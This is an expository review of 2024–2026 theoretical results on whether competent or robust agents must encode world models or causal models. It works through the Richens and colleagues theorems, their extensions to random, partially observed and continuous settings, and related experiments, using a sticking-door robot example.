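Richens and colleagues note that someone with an exact model of the environment (its transition function) can build an optimal agent by planning with it. The planner calculates the chance of success for each possible course of action and chooses the best. This assumes that the planner makes no mistakes and has enough computing time.

Errors in an approximate model compound as the goals get deeper. Suppose a robot plans perfectly but believes that the swollen door opens 33% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. With 10 trials, it chooses correctly between "at most k" and "more than k" successes for every k. With 100 trials, it aims for more than 32 successes, which has a chance of 0.29, instead of at most 32, which has a chance of 0.71, so it falls 59% short of the best possible chance. With 1,000 trials, its worst choice falls about 98% short.

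The theorem and its converse therefore don't yet characterize the agents that have approximate models, because a given level of competence isn't equivalent to a given level of accuracy. According to the theorem, an agent with a failure rate of 0.59 on goals with 100 trials must encode the probability of 0.3 to within about 0.07. But a robot whose model is wrong by 0.07 can have a failure rate above 0.9 on the same goals. The equivalence does hold in the exact case, since the policy of an agent that is optimal at every depth determines the exact transition function, and that function is enough to construct such a policy.

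### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five different states. The researchers trained 10 agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

They recovered the models with a simpler procedure that has weaker guarantees. The agent first chooses between one success and one failure, which shows which of the two is more likely. It then chooses between a run of the likelier outcome and shorter runs of the other. For the swollen door, ten failures in a row have a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Two successes in a row have a chance of 0.09, and three have a chance of 0.027, so the robot switches from successes to failures when the run of successes reaches three. Solving p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10, where 2.5 is the midpoint between two and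 three successes, gives an estimate of 0.28. Each of these goals has only two alternatives, whereas the original goal with 10 trials has 1,024, one for every possible order of successes and failures.

The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the agents.

| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
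| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every amount of experience and goal depth tested, the agents failed some goals completely (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Such failures are to be expected if small errors compound. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. Richens and colleagues also calculated the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. The models' average error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, the same rate as in the theorem.

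That result compares agents with different amounts of experience. For any one agent, asking about deeper goals soon does little to reduce the error. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error falls from 0.066 to 0.034 between depths 10 and 50, but only from 0.032 to 0.031 between depths 100 and 600. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents themselves learned. With 100 combinations of state and action, an agent taking 10,000 random steps tries each one about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically leaves an error of about 0.03.

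A more important limitation is that the agents were model-based, meaning they learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The recovery procedure had access only to their choices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether choices reveal a model. But it couldn't show that a model forms in an agent that nobody designed to have one.

### What "contain" commits the theorem to

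Richens and colleagues have changed how they describe their result. The conference version of their paper, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), states that "general agents are world models". The later version replaces "are" with "contain". The conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues used a blunter slogan, "Agents = World models".

"Contain" is the most accurate of these, but the information is in the whole policy, which includes what the agent would do for every possible goal. When the agent pursues a single goal, an observer sees only one of the many first actions that the procedure needs. To see the others, the observer must be able to repeatedly return the agent to its starting state and give it another goal.

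Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to find the goal. The new procedure uses a policy and goals to find the model. In each case, someone works out the missing item from the other two, whether or not the agent has done the same calculation. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model, and they make no claim about what it "knows" in a deeper sense. They aim to recover the environment's true dynamics, which may differ from what the agent believes.

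One of the more ambitious conclusions Richens and colleagues draw is that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Model-free training rewards an agent for good behaviour without building an explicit predictor of the environment. The theorem shows that if this training succeeds on a wide enough range of goals, the resulting policy will encode the transition function anyway. It doesn't show that the training must fail, only that model-free methods can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, which is the point Richens and colleagues emphasise. Whether it's easier to learn this explicitly or as a by-product is a separate, practical question.

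*What Should a Robot Dream About?*, an essay by a doctoral researcher who trains world models for robots, accepts the theorem but objects to how people cite it. The essay argues that an agent's world model may be far less accurate than planning new behaviour requires, since the error bounds allow for a sparse model of common transitions. The door example supports this, because a model that is wrong by 0.03 leads to good choices over 10 trials and terrible ones over 1,000. Richens and colleagues argue that competence at some simple sets of tasks implies enough knowledge to generalise to any task "in principle", but for an agent with a fixed failure rate and depth, that holds only for new tasks that can tolerate the remaining error.

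### Are the goals too convenient?

The goals in the proof may assume what they are meant to establish. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) describes success at these goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. When an agent chooses between "at most 3" and "more than 3" successes, it is close to answering a question about a probability, using an action instead of words.

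Cifuentes points out that the agent only has to reason at the first step, when it works out which alternative is likelier. After that, it could move at random, because the goals only require reaching the right state "eventually", and the agent will get back there sooner or later. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

These objections concern which agents the theorem covers, not whether its proof is valid. A person who opens doors all day would probably be bad at choosing whether to aim for at most 32 successes in 100 pushes or for more than 32, and most of us would still call that person competent with doors. If "general" means competent at every goal up to some depth, the person isn't general, and the theorem doesn't apply. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so this standard is extremely demanding.

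The proof itself needs far fewer goals, roughly one per trial for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also suffice. The goals the proof does use, however, are still the strange ones.

*World Models in Pieces* challenges the assumption of a single failure rate for all goals. It considers any policy that is deterministic, depends only on the latest state and isn't optimal. It proves that for any failure rate below 1, there is some depth at which the policy exceeds that rate on some goal. The paper concludes that it's futile to look for guarantees that hold across all goals.

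That conclusion goes further than the proof. The original theorem assumes a failure rate only up to a given depth, and an agent could meet that condition even if it fails at some greater depth. The proof also leaves out policies that use the agent's history, which an agent would use to keep track of the sub-goals it has met. The practical complaint is still a good one, because every agent in the experiment failed some goals completely, and any agent with a slightly wrong model is likely to do the same at sufficient depth. The best available reply is that a low average failure rate was enough to recover an accurate model in the experiment, but this was in one small environment, and no theorem backs it up.

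*World Models in Pieces* proposes testing one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. The agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For the swollen door and 10 trials, three successes are more likely than either two or four, so a perfect robot switches from choosing r + 1 to choosing r at r = 3. This places the transition's probability between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is 0.32. The error is guaranteed to be at most 0.045, compared with 0.145 in the original theorem.

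This advantage depends on the agent being nearly perfect. When there are many trials, neighbouring numbers of successes are almost equally likely, so a slightly imperfect agent can choose wrongly with little loss of performance. If δ = 0.1, more trials can't bring the guaranteed error for the door below 0.026, and beyond about 300 trials the original bound is better. The algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, because it certifies a transition only if the true value lies in the range it finds. It can therefore certify an agent's model only of an environment whose transition probabilities are already known.

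### Agents that nobody gave a model

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) addresses two of these concerns. The agents in the paper learn no explicit model, and their goals are ordinary reward functions, such as a reward for reaching a particular place.

These agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. If the estimates are right, an action's Q-value is the average worth of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Q-learning, the standard method, adjusts the Q-values to fit the environment. In P-learning, Letcher and colleagues instead keep the Q-values fixed and look for an environment that fits them.

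Suppose a robot has a goal for which an open door is worth 10 and a closed door is worth 6, and its Q-value for pushing the door is 7.2. If p is the probability that pushing opens the door, then 10p + 6(1 − p) = 7.2, so p = 0.3. If the door can also jam, there are two unknown probabilities and only one equation, so many combinations of probabilities fit the same Q-value. Researchers call this problem value equivalence. A second goal with different values adds another equation, which can be enough to determine both probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is typically enough in a finite environment without randomness. When outcomes are random, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

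They tested this in FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms. Near-perfect recovery required one goal when movement was deterministic, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm, they trained agents on only four goals, all about the arm's position, but the recovered model was also accurate about velocity. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching particular velocities, even though the original agents were never given velocity goals. Across agents, the rank correlation between performance and the accuracy of the recovered model was 0.98.

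Compared with the 2025 experiment, this is better evidence that models form without anyone designing them. The success with velocities also partly answers the worry that such models are too crude for new tasks. But P-learning needs the agent's Q-values and the reward functions, so an observer who can see only the agent's actions can't use it.

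## Agents that act at random, see only part of the world, or pursue fewer goals

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that never act at random, see the whole state of their environment, and meet the same performance standard on every goal up to some depth. Few real agents fit this description. Many trained policies are partly random, robots have limited sensors, and every agent performs poorly on some goals. In 2026 several researchers relaxed these assumptions. Their results depend less on how much of the environment the agent sees, and more on how its goals are worded, than one might expect.

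### Agents that hedge

Cifuentes first considers agents that act at random, keeping the goals that Richens and colleagues used. The robot's first action commits it to either "at most k" or "more than k" successes in n trials. A deterministic robot has to pick one, but a random robot can choose each with some probability, so the observer now looks at those probabilities.

Let F be the chance of the likelier alternative, and q the probability that the robot chooses it. The robot then succeeds with probability at most qF + (1 − q)(1 − F). Since the best possible chance is F, a robot with failure rate δ must satisfy

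qF + (1 − q)(1 − F) ≥ (1 − δ)F

Writing F as ½ + ε and solving for q gives

q ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε)

If the alternatives are almost equally likely, ε is tiny and the right-hand side is negative, so the robot's choice is unrestricted. The minimum for q rises with ε. Once ε exceeds δ/(2(1 − δ)), the minimum is above one half and the robot must favour the likelier alternative.

But ε can't be more than one half, so the robot has to favour one alternative only if δ is below one half. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half the time on all of these goals, however often the door sticks. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so this robot never falls short of it by more than half. A robot can therefore meet a standard of δ = 0.5 while choosing the same way in every environment. A deterministic robot can't split its choices like this, which is why the original theorem still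 holds at δ = 0.99. Cifuentes attributes the limit to using goals with two alternatives. A robot choosing at random among ten would do much worse, so goals with more alternatives might allow a higher failure rate.

Cifuentes gives an example with a transition probability of 0.35, 20 trials and δ = 0.2. In this example, the robot must favour the likelier alternative once that alternative's probability exceeds 0.625.

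| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Least probability the robot can give the likelier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The observer finds the largest k at which the robot is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k", and divides that k by the number of trials. In Cifuentes's example, k is 6 and the estimate is 6/20, or 0.30. For another robot that met the same standard, k could have been 5 or 7, making the estimate 0.25 or 0.35.

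The general guarantee is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

In the example, this bound is about 0.23, more than twice the largest error that can occur. The original bound for a deterministic robot would be 0.12. The error still shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but L grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes suggests that a random agent can get by with a shallower understanding of its environment, just as some randomised algorithms can test whether a number is prime using less mathematics than the best deterministic method. The bound supports a narrower claim about what an observer can infer from the agent's actions, because a robot that knew the exact probability could still hedge, and the observer's estimate would lose just as much accuracy. An observer who sees only actions also has to ask the same question many times to learn which action the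 robot favours.

### A robot in the dark

The policy in the original proof keeps returning to the relevant state for another trial, so a robot that can't tell where it is can't follow it. Cifuentes gives an example in which two states look the same, but the robot must take a different action in each to reach a third state. If the robot considers only its latest observation and always responds to the same observation with the same action, it never reaches the third state, but it eventually does if it moves at random.

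The same trick makes the theorem hold when the robot can't see. Suppose the robot picks every action at random after its first choice. In a finite environment where every state is reachable, it is certain to try the relevant action in the relevant state again and again. Each time it pushes the closed door, the door opens with the usual probability, whether or not the robot knows what it has just done. The number of successes in n trials therefore follows the same binomial distribution as before. No policy can improve the chances of success, because nothing the robot does changes how likely a push is to open the door. The best possible chances are therefore the same whether or not the robot can see, and Cifuentes's bound for random policies applies unchanged.

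In the sticking-door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between pushing and waiting needs fewer than 30 steps, on average, to complete 10 trials on the swollen door, only about twice as many as a robot that can see.

Suppose the robot's sensors give the same reading in every state. According to the theorem, if the robot is competent, its policy still encodes how often the door sticks. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals, which test only the first choice and refer to the true state of the door. The robot can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it, so someone who can see the door has to judge whether it succeeded.

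It is hard to see how such a robot would become competent, because it can't learn the figure of 0.3 from its own sensors. A designer could write the figure into it, or a trainer who watches the door could reward it for good first choices, but otherwise it would probably fail. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that in any environment where learning a model is infeasible, an agent isn't guaranteed to generalise to deep goals. So in a fully hidden environment, the theorem's main implication may be that competent agents will be rare.

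The goals also set no time limit. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row to reach the end of a corridor, and any mistake sends it back to the start. A robot that knows the way reaches the end in 20 steps. One that chooses at random needs about two million steps on average, but it does equally well on these goals.

Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness could break the theorem. With such a penalty, the value of a goal would depend on how quickly the agent could return for each trial, and therefore on many transitions at once, so the switching point would no longer isolate a single probability. Recovery might still be possible. Letcher and colleagues recover models from Q-values that give later rewards less weight, though only in fully observed environments.

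### Goals about what the agent can observe

Stating goals in terms of observations lets the agent tell whether it has succeeded, but if every state looks the same, an observer can learn nothing about the transition function from how the agent pursues these goals. Suppose the robot's only observation is darkness, and its goal is to push and then observe darkness. It succeeds by pushing, whether pushes open the door 30% or 90% of the time. Success at any other goal of this kind also depends only on the robot's own actions. The same policy is therefore optimal for every possible door, so an observer can't infer from it how often pushes open this one. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

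The clicking sensor is one such case. It clicks 90% of the time when the door is open and 20% when it is closed. The swollen door opens on 30% of pushes, so after one push on the closed door the chance of a click is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. Goals about clicks could reveal this number. But a door that opens on 60% of pushes, with a sensor that clicks 55% of the time when it is open and 20% when it is closed, also gives 0.41. A second push distinguishes the two, because the chance of a click rises to 0.56 with the first door and 0.49 with the second. If two environments gave every sequence of observations the same probability, whatever the robot did, no goal about observations could distinguish them. An observer can therefore recover at most a model of what the agent will observe, which may fit several different hidden mechanisms.

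A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard formal description of an environment with hidden states. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent in a POMDP must implicitly encode a predictive model of its environment's observation dynamics if it is optimal on a rich enough class of goals. Their main additional assumption is that the environment runs in episodes and can be reset.

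Resets matter under partial observation because what the agent should expect depends on its whole history. To ask a new question about the closed door, an observer has to recreate that history by restarting until the same observations recur. With full observation, the observer only has to wait until the robot is back at the closed door.

This could take very long, because a history with 20 sensor readings, each about equally likely to be a click or silence, recurs about once in a million attempts. Goyal and Yadav show that the observer can instead accept any history that leads to nearly the same belief state. These imperfect resets add a small, bounded error but reduce the number of samples exponentially. The door example shows why this is plausible. Its belief state is a single number, the chance that the door is open. If this chance differs by at most 0.05 between two histories, the chance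 of any later sequence of clicks, given the same actions, also differs by at most 0.05. The observer can therefore use thousands of different histories interchangeably.

The result assumes that agents are optimal on these goals, but real agents make mistakes. An observer must also be able to judge which histories lead to similar belief states, which is harder when the dynamics are unknown.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows mistakes as long as the agent's shortfall is small on average. Each goal is a bet, given the agent's history, on whether a certain sequence of actions will produce certain observations. The agent reports its bet separately, and the report has no effect on the environment.

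Bets at even odds aren't enough to determine a probability, because they show only whether it is above or below one half. Nayebi proves this with an environment that amounts to a hidden lamp. Once the agent can see the lamp, it shows the same colour forever. The best bet on any question about the lamp is the same whether the chance of green is 0.6 or 0.9, so even a perfect record of the agent's bets leaves the probability unknown.

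Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the observations and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The observer repeats the question with K lotteries whose chances of winning are spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is then at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average shortfall. With 10 lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for an agent with an average shortfall of 1%. If the predictions also change linearly with each new observation, the observer can recover the rule by which they change.

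An agent that does well at these bets is almost by definition a good forecaster, so being able to read off its forecasts is not very surprising. Nayebi's theorem about memory is more informative. Suppose the robot in the dark can switch on a light. The swollen door is open with probability 0.83 after five pushes, but certainly closed after five pushes and a wait. In both cases the robot's latest observation is darkness. If its memory is also the same, it has to make the same bet on whether the light will show an open door, so it must do badly in at least one case. Nayebi proves that any agent whose memory merges such histories must fall short by at least a certain amount on average, and that this amount rises with how often the histories come up. This is a conclusion about what is inside the agent, though it applies only where the right bets are opposite and fairly confident.

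### Choosing between two long runs

For fully observed environments, Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that an agent must be good at. A goal in the original proof can join a thousand or more alternative sequences, while Cifuentes uses goals of width 2, which join only two. These goals are used to compare runs of successes with runs of failures, much as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment. If p is the probability of success, the chance of r successes in a row is pʳ and the chance of s failures in a row is (1 − p)ˢ. Cifuentes proves how accurate this comparison can be.

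An optimal agent chooses the successes when pʳ is larger. Taking logarithms, this means that r/s is smaller than

α = log(1 − p) / log p

The observer fixes s at n and increases r until the agent switches to the failures. The value of r at the switch places α within an interval of length 1/n. Each α between 0 and 1 corresponds to one value of p between 0 and ½, so p also lies within a known interval. (If p is above ½, the observer swaps successes and failures.) For the swollen door, α is about 0.296. With n = 10, the robot switches at r = 3, so p lies between 0.245 and 0.302. With n = 100, it switches at r = 30, so p lies between 0.297 and 0.302.

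In general the error is of order log n / n, which eventually falls much faster than the original 1/√n. The logarithm comes from rare transitions. When p is small, α is roughly p/log(1/p), so an error of 1/n in α becomes an error of about log(1/p)/n in p. If p is so small that the agent prefers n failures in a row to a single success, the observer estimates p as zero, with an error of at most about log n / n.

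An imperfect agent does almost as well here. Each extra success multiplies the run's probability by 0.3, so even a robot with a failure rate of one half can go wrong only when the two runs' probabilities are within a factor of two of each other. Such errors move the switching point by about one step. Cifuentes's proof assumes a deterministic agent and a failure rate below one half, but Cifuentes thinks a higher rate would probably work too.

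The door has four combinations of state and action, so a basic goal can name any of 16 sets of them. Ignoring the words for timing, this gives 4,096 sequences of depth three. An agent that must handle any combination of these sequences faces 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ goals, while one that must handle only pairs faces about eight million. With only pairs, the number of goals grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially.

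Although these goals are simpler to state, they are harder to learn from experience. With n = 100, the robot must choose between 30 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, each with a chance of around three in ten quadrillion. It will practically never achieve either, so rewarding success could not teach it which to prefer. It still counts as incompetent if it chooses wrongly, because the failure rate is a relative measure. With the original goals, the two alternatives near the switching point each have a chance of around one half, so an agent could learn from the results.

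Rare transitions also take longer to detect. If the door jams on 1% of pushes, the original procedure can begin to detect this from a perfect robot's choices at 69 trials. In Cifuentes's comparison, the robot prefers a run without jams to a single jam until the run reaches 459 pushes.

### Agents that are good at only some things

Cifuentes uses fewer goals but still requires the agent to meet the standard on every one. Nayebi keeps the original goals and requires the agent to meet the standard only on average, including in fully observed environments. To form an estimate, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" for all values of k, subtracts one half and divides the result by n. For one choice of the constants in Nayebi's theorem, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/n.

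This result gives some theoretical support to Richens and colleagues' finding that agents with a low average failure rate encode accurate models. The result is weaker than a guarantee for every goal, because deeper goals shrink only the first term. An average shortfall of 4% leaves a possible error of 0.06, however large n is. The error is also an average over all transitions, so the agent could be completely wrong about a few of them.

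In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) limit the world model to affordances. An affordance is a combination of a state and an action in which the action does what it is meant to do. Picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. They prove that a deterministic agent that plans well on most tasks with its afforded actions encodes a partial world model that covers those actions.

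Their agent may fall short of the best possible chance by up to ζ, and may miss even this standard with probability q on any given task. For tasks of depth n, the error in a recovered probability has a typical size of

φ = ½ √[(1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))]

The probability that the error exceeds φ by ε or more is at most ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)). For example, if ζ = 0.1, q = 0.05 and n = 1,000, then φ is about 0.017 and the chance of an error above 0.028 is less than one in 2,000.

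These numbers depend on the assumption that failures on different tasks are independent, but an agent's failures usually have common causes. If a robot believes that the swollen door opens half the time, it will make the wrong choice for every k between the true switching point and the one it expects. A long series of mistakes is then quite likely, though it would be almost impossible if failures were independent. The theorem therefore suits agents that make random mistakes better than agents with a false belief.

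The experiments by Khetarpal and colleagues address a different question, whether partial models help with planning. They had a language model predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm moved blocks on a table. They ran each search four times with three blocks. A search restricted to afforded actions found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found none in any run. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that a planner can do better with a model that leaves most things out.

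An agent's model may also be accurate in some places and poor in others. *World Models in Pieces* describes an experiment in which an agent planned routes through a 625-state maze using a model learned from limited experience. The researchers first used their certification procedure to find transitions that the agent modelled accurately. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. A single failure rate for the whole maze would not have shown this difference.

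The extreme case is an agent with only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* measures how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns about it from being told the optimal policy. For an ordinary goal, such as maximizing a reward that depends on the state, they learn n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. By symmetry, each is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

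In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the 2025 experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. The transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. An observer who already knew something about the environment might learn even less. For example, anyone who knows that pushing opens doors and waiting doesn't will learn nothing from a robot that pushes. So an optimal agent with a single goal carries some information about its environment, but far too little to reconstruct the transition function.

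### Continuous environments and doors that stay open

All the results based on counting trials need a finite environment. A robot arm can be at any angle and move at any speed, so it has infinitely many possible transitions and may never be in exactly the same state twice. Letcher and colleagues extend their method to such cases. In an environment that isn't random, accurate Q-values uniquely determine the dynamics if the agent has a goal of the form "get close to this point" for every point in the space and a margin around it. With some smoother rewards, a finite number of goals is enough. For environments that are both continuous and random, Letcher and colleagues prove the result only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal, and leave the general case as a conjecture.

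In practice, Letcher and colleagues needed far fewer goals than the theory requires. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, they trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The two recovered models were nearly identical, with a squared difference about 42 times smaller than that between either model and the truth. They take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, perhaps because of how the agents were built or how the models were extracted, so agreement between two agents is weak evidence that either is right.

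Their theorems for finite environments also drop the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. Without a spring on the sticking door, the robot could never try it ten times. An observer with access to the robot's Q-values doesn't need those trials, because one of the Q-values is the value of pushing a closed door. The robot must still have learned this value accurately, which would probably require many closed doors during training.

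Cifuentes, Nayebi, and Letcher and colleagues all assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. A door that swells in damp weather breaks this assumption unless the state includes the dampness. If the robot cannot measure dampness, part of that state is hidden, and the robot must infer the weather from how often its pushes fail.

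## When an agent must know causes: adapting to changed environments

The theorems about goals keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. A robot that works in many buildings may instead keep the same goal while its environment changes, and a damp cellar or a freshly planed door will change what it should do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that can cope with enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what in the environment affects what.

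### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose a room is damp on half of mornings. The door sticks on 70% of damp mornings and 10% of dry ones, because damp swells the wood. The graph has one arrow, from dampness to sticking. The graph and these three probabilities form a causal Bayesian network, which gives the probability of every combination of the variables' values. For example, the room is damp and the door sticks on 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, of mornings.

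An intervention is a change made from outside. If a humidifier keeps the room damp every morning, the probability of damp rises from 0.5 to 1 and the other probabilities stay the same, so the door sticks 70% of the time. If someone wedges the door so that it always sticks, the room is still damp on half of all mornings, because no arrow runs from the door to the room. Without either intervention, the door sticks on 40% of mornings, and the room is damp on 35/40, or 87.5%, of those, so observing that the door sticks is evidence that the room is damp.

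Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as fixing it or swapping damp for dry. More complicated interventions could presuppose knowledge of the causal graph. For example, an intervention can't make the dampness depend on the door if the door depends on the dampness, because the graph would then contain a loop. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

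### What the theorem says

The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. It knows which intervention or mixture applies. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own, which is an absolute amount, unlike the failure rate δ in the goal theorems, which is a fraction.

According to the theorem, if an agent's regret is at most some small amount under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine an approximate causal network, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. If the regret is zero, the network is exact. The network covers every variable that influences the utility, directly or through other variables, including any that the agent never observes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition.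 To control the utility despite disturbances, the agent must account for whatever affects the utility, then for whatever affects those things, and so on back through the graph.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

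Telling the agent what has changed makes the theorem stronger. An agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the message, so the theorem applies to it too.

### Finding the mixture where the decision changes

The damp room illustrates the proof, with numbers from an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). Each morning, a robot that can't sense the dampness announces whether the door will stick. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer knows the scoring rule but none of the probabilities, and can ask what the robot would announce under any mixture of interventions.

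The observer first uses a mixture in which the humidifier runs with probability q, and otherwise a carpenter planes the door so that it can't stick. The door then sticks with probability 0.7q. A perfect robot starts announcing "sticks" when this probability exceeds one half, which happens once q passes 5/7. The observer sees the robot's answer change there and solves p × 5/7 = 1/2, where p is the probability that the door sticks when the humidifier runs, to get p = 0.7.

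Two more mixtures give the other probabilities:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Robot switches at | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| humidifier | planed door | q = 5/7 | sticks on 70% of damp mornings |
| dehumidifier | wedged door | q = 5/9 | sticks on 10% of dry mornings |
| no change | wedged door | q = 5/6 | sticks on 40% of ordinary mornings |

Since the first two results differ, dampness affects the door. If w is the chance of a damp morning, then 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.4, so w = 0.5. The observer has learned how often the room is damp, even though the robot never senses dampness and gets no reward for predicting it. The general proof works in the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and moving back through the graph to their causes.

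The probability q serves as an adjustable threshold, as the number k did in the 2025 theorem. In that theorem, the threshold came from long goals. This robot has a single goal and considers only the current morning, so the threshold comes from the variety of environments instead.

If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the estimate will be between 0.67 and 0.74. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error. With a regret of 0.4, the robot could announce "free" even when the humidifier always runs, so it might never switch. Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate in the 2025 theorem, but nothing here makes up for high regret, so only agents with low regret must have an accurate model.

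An observer studying an imperfect agent can also miss weak causes. If dampness raised the chance of sticking only from 0.66 to 0.70, the ranges for the two estimates would overlap, and the observer couldn't tell whether dampness had any effect. Richens and Everitt leave out the arrow in such cases, so the recovered graph may be missing some arrows but contains no false ones.

They also prove a converse, that someone with a slightly wrong causal network can calculate policies whose regret grows in proportion to the network's errors. Competence therefore tracks accuracy more closely than in the 2025 theorem, where small errors compound over long goals. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how to plan with a causal model when the state is partly hidden and the environment is unfamiliar. The agent keeps a joint belief about the state and about which environment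 it is in.

### How much the assumptions carry

The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which no real agent is likely to manage. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still encode part of the network, but they don't prove how much.

Two other assumptions are milder. The first is that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent could then do well while knowing nothing. The second rules out rare cases in which the probabilities are finely balanced. For example, if dampness changed how widely a payoff varied but not its average, the best decision would never depend on dampness, so nothing about dampness could be inferred from the agent's choices.

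A sceptic could object that the argument is circular. The agent takes a description of an intervention as input and returns a good response, so perhaps the theorem already assumes a grasp of causes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) even defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Richens and Everitt's best reply is that each response is only a choice of action, and it is surprising that such choices are enough to work out how hidden variables affect one another. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that few agents receive a description of what has changed.

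The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that matters to the utility. For example, saying that a door will stick doesn't affect the door, but pushing it does. The theorem therefore covers tasks such as classification and prediction but excludes most of what robots do. Richens and Everitt thought this assumption mainly simplified the proof and that others could remove it.

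### When the agent's decision changes the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the assumption that there is no mediation, so a decision can affect the utility through the environment. In the workshop version, an AI system controls a lawn sprinkler. The system observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its reward depends on whether the grass is wet and whether it used the sprinkler.

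Their procedure also looks for the mixture at which the best decision changes, but it requires the observer to know more beforehand. Besides the list of variables and the utility function, the observer needs to know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and how likely each outcome is given those causes. For the sprinkler, this means knowing how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of rain and sprinkler use. The procedure can then recover how the month affects the rain. So in a one-step task, the observer must already know the direct effects of the agent's own action, which were the whole content of the model in the 2025 theorem.

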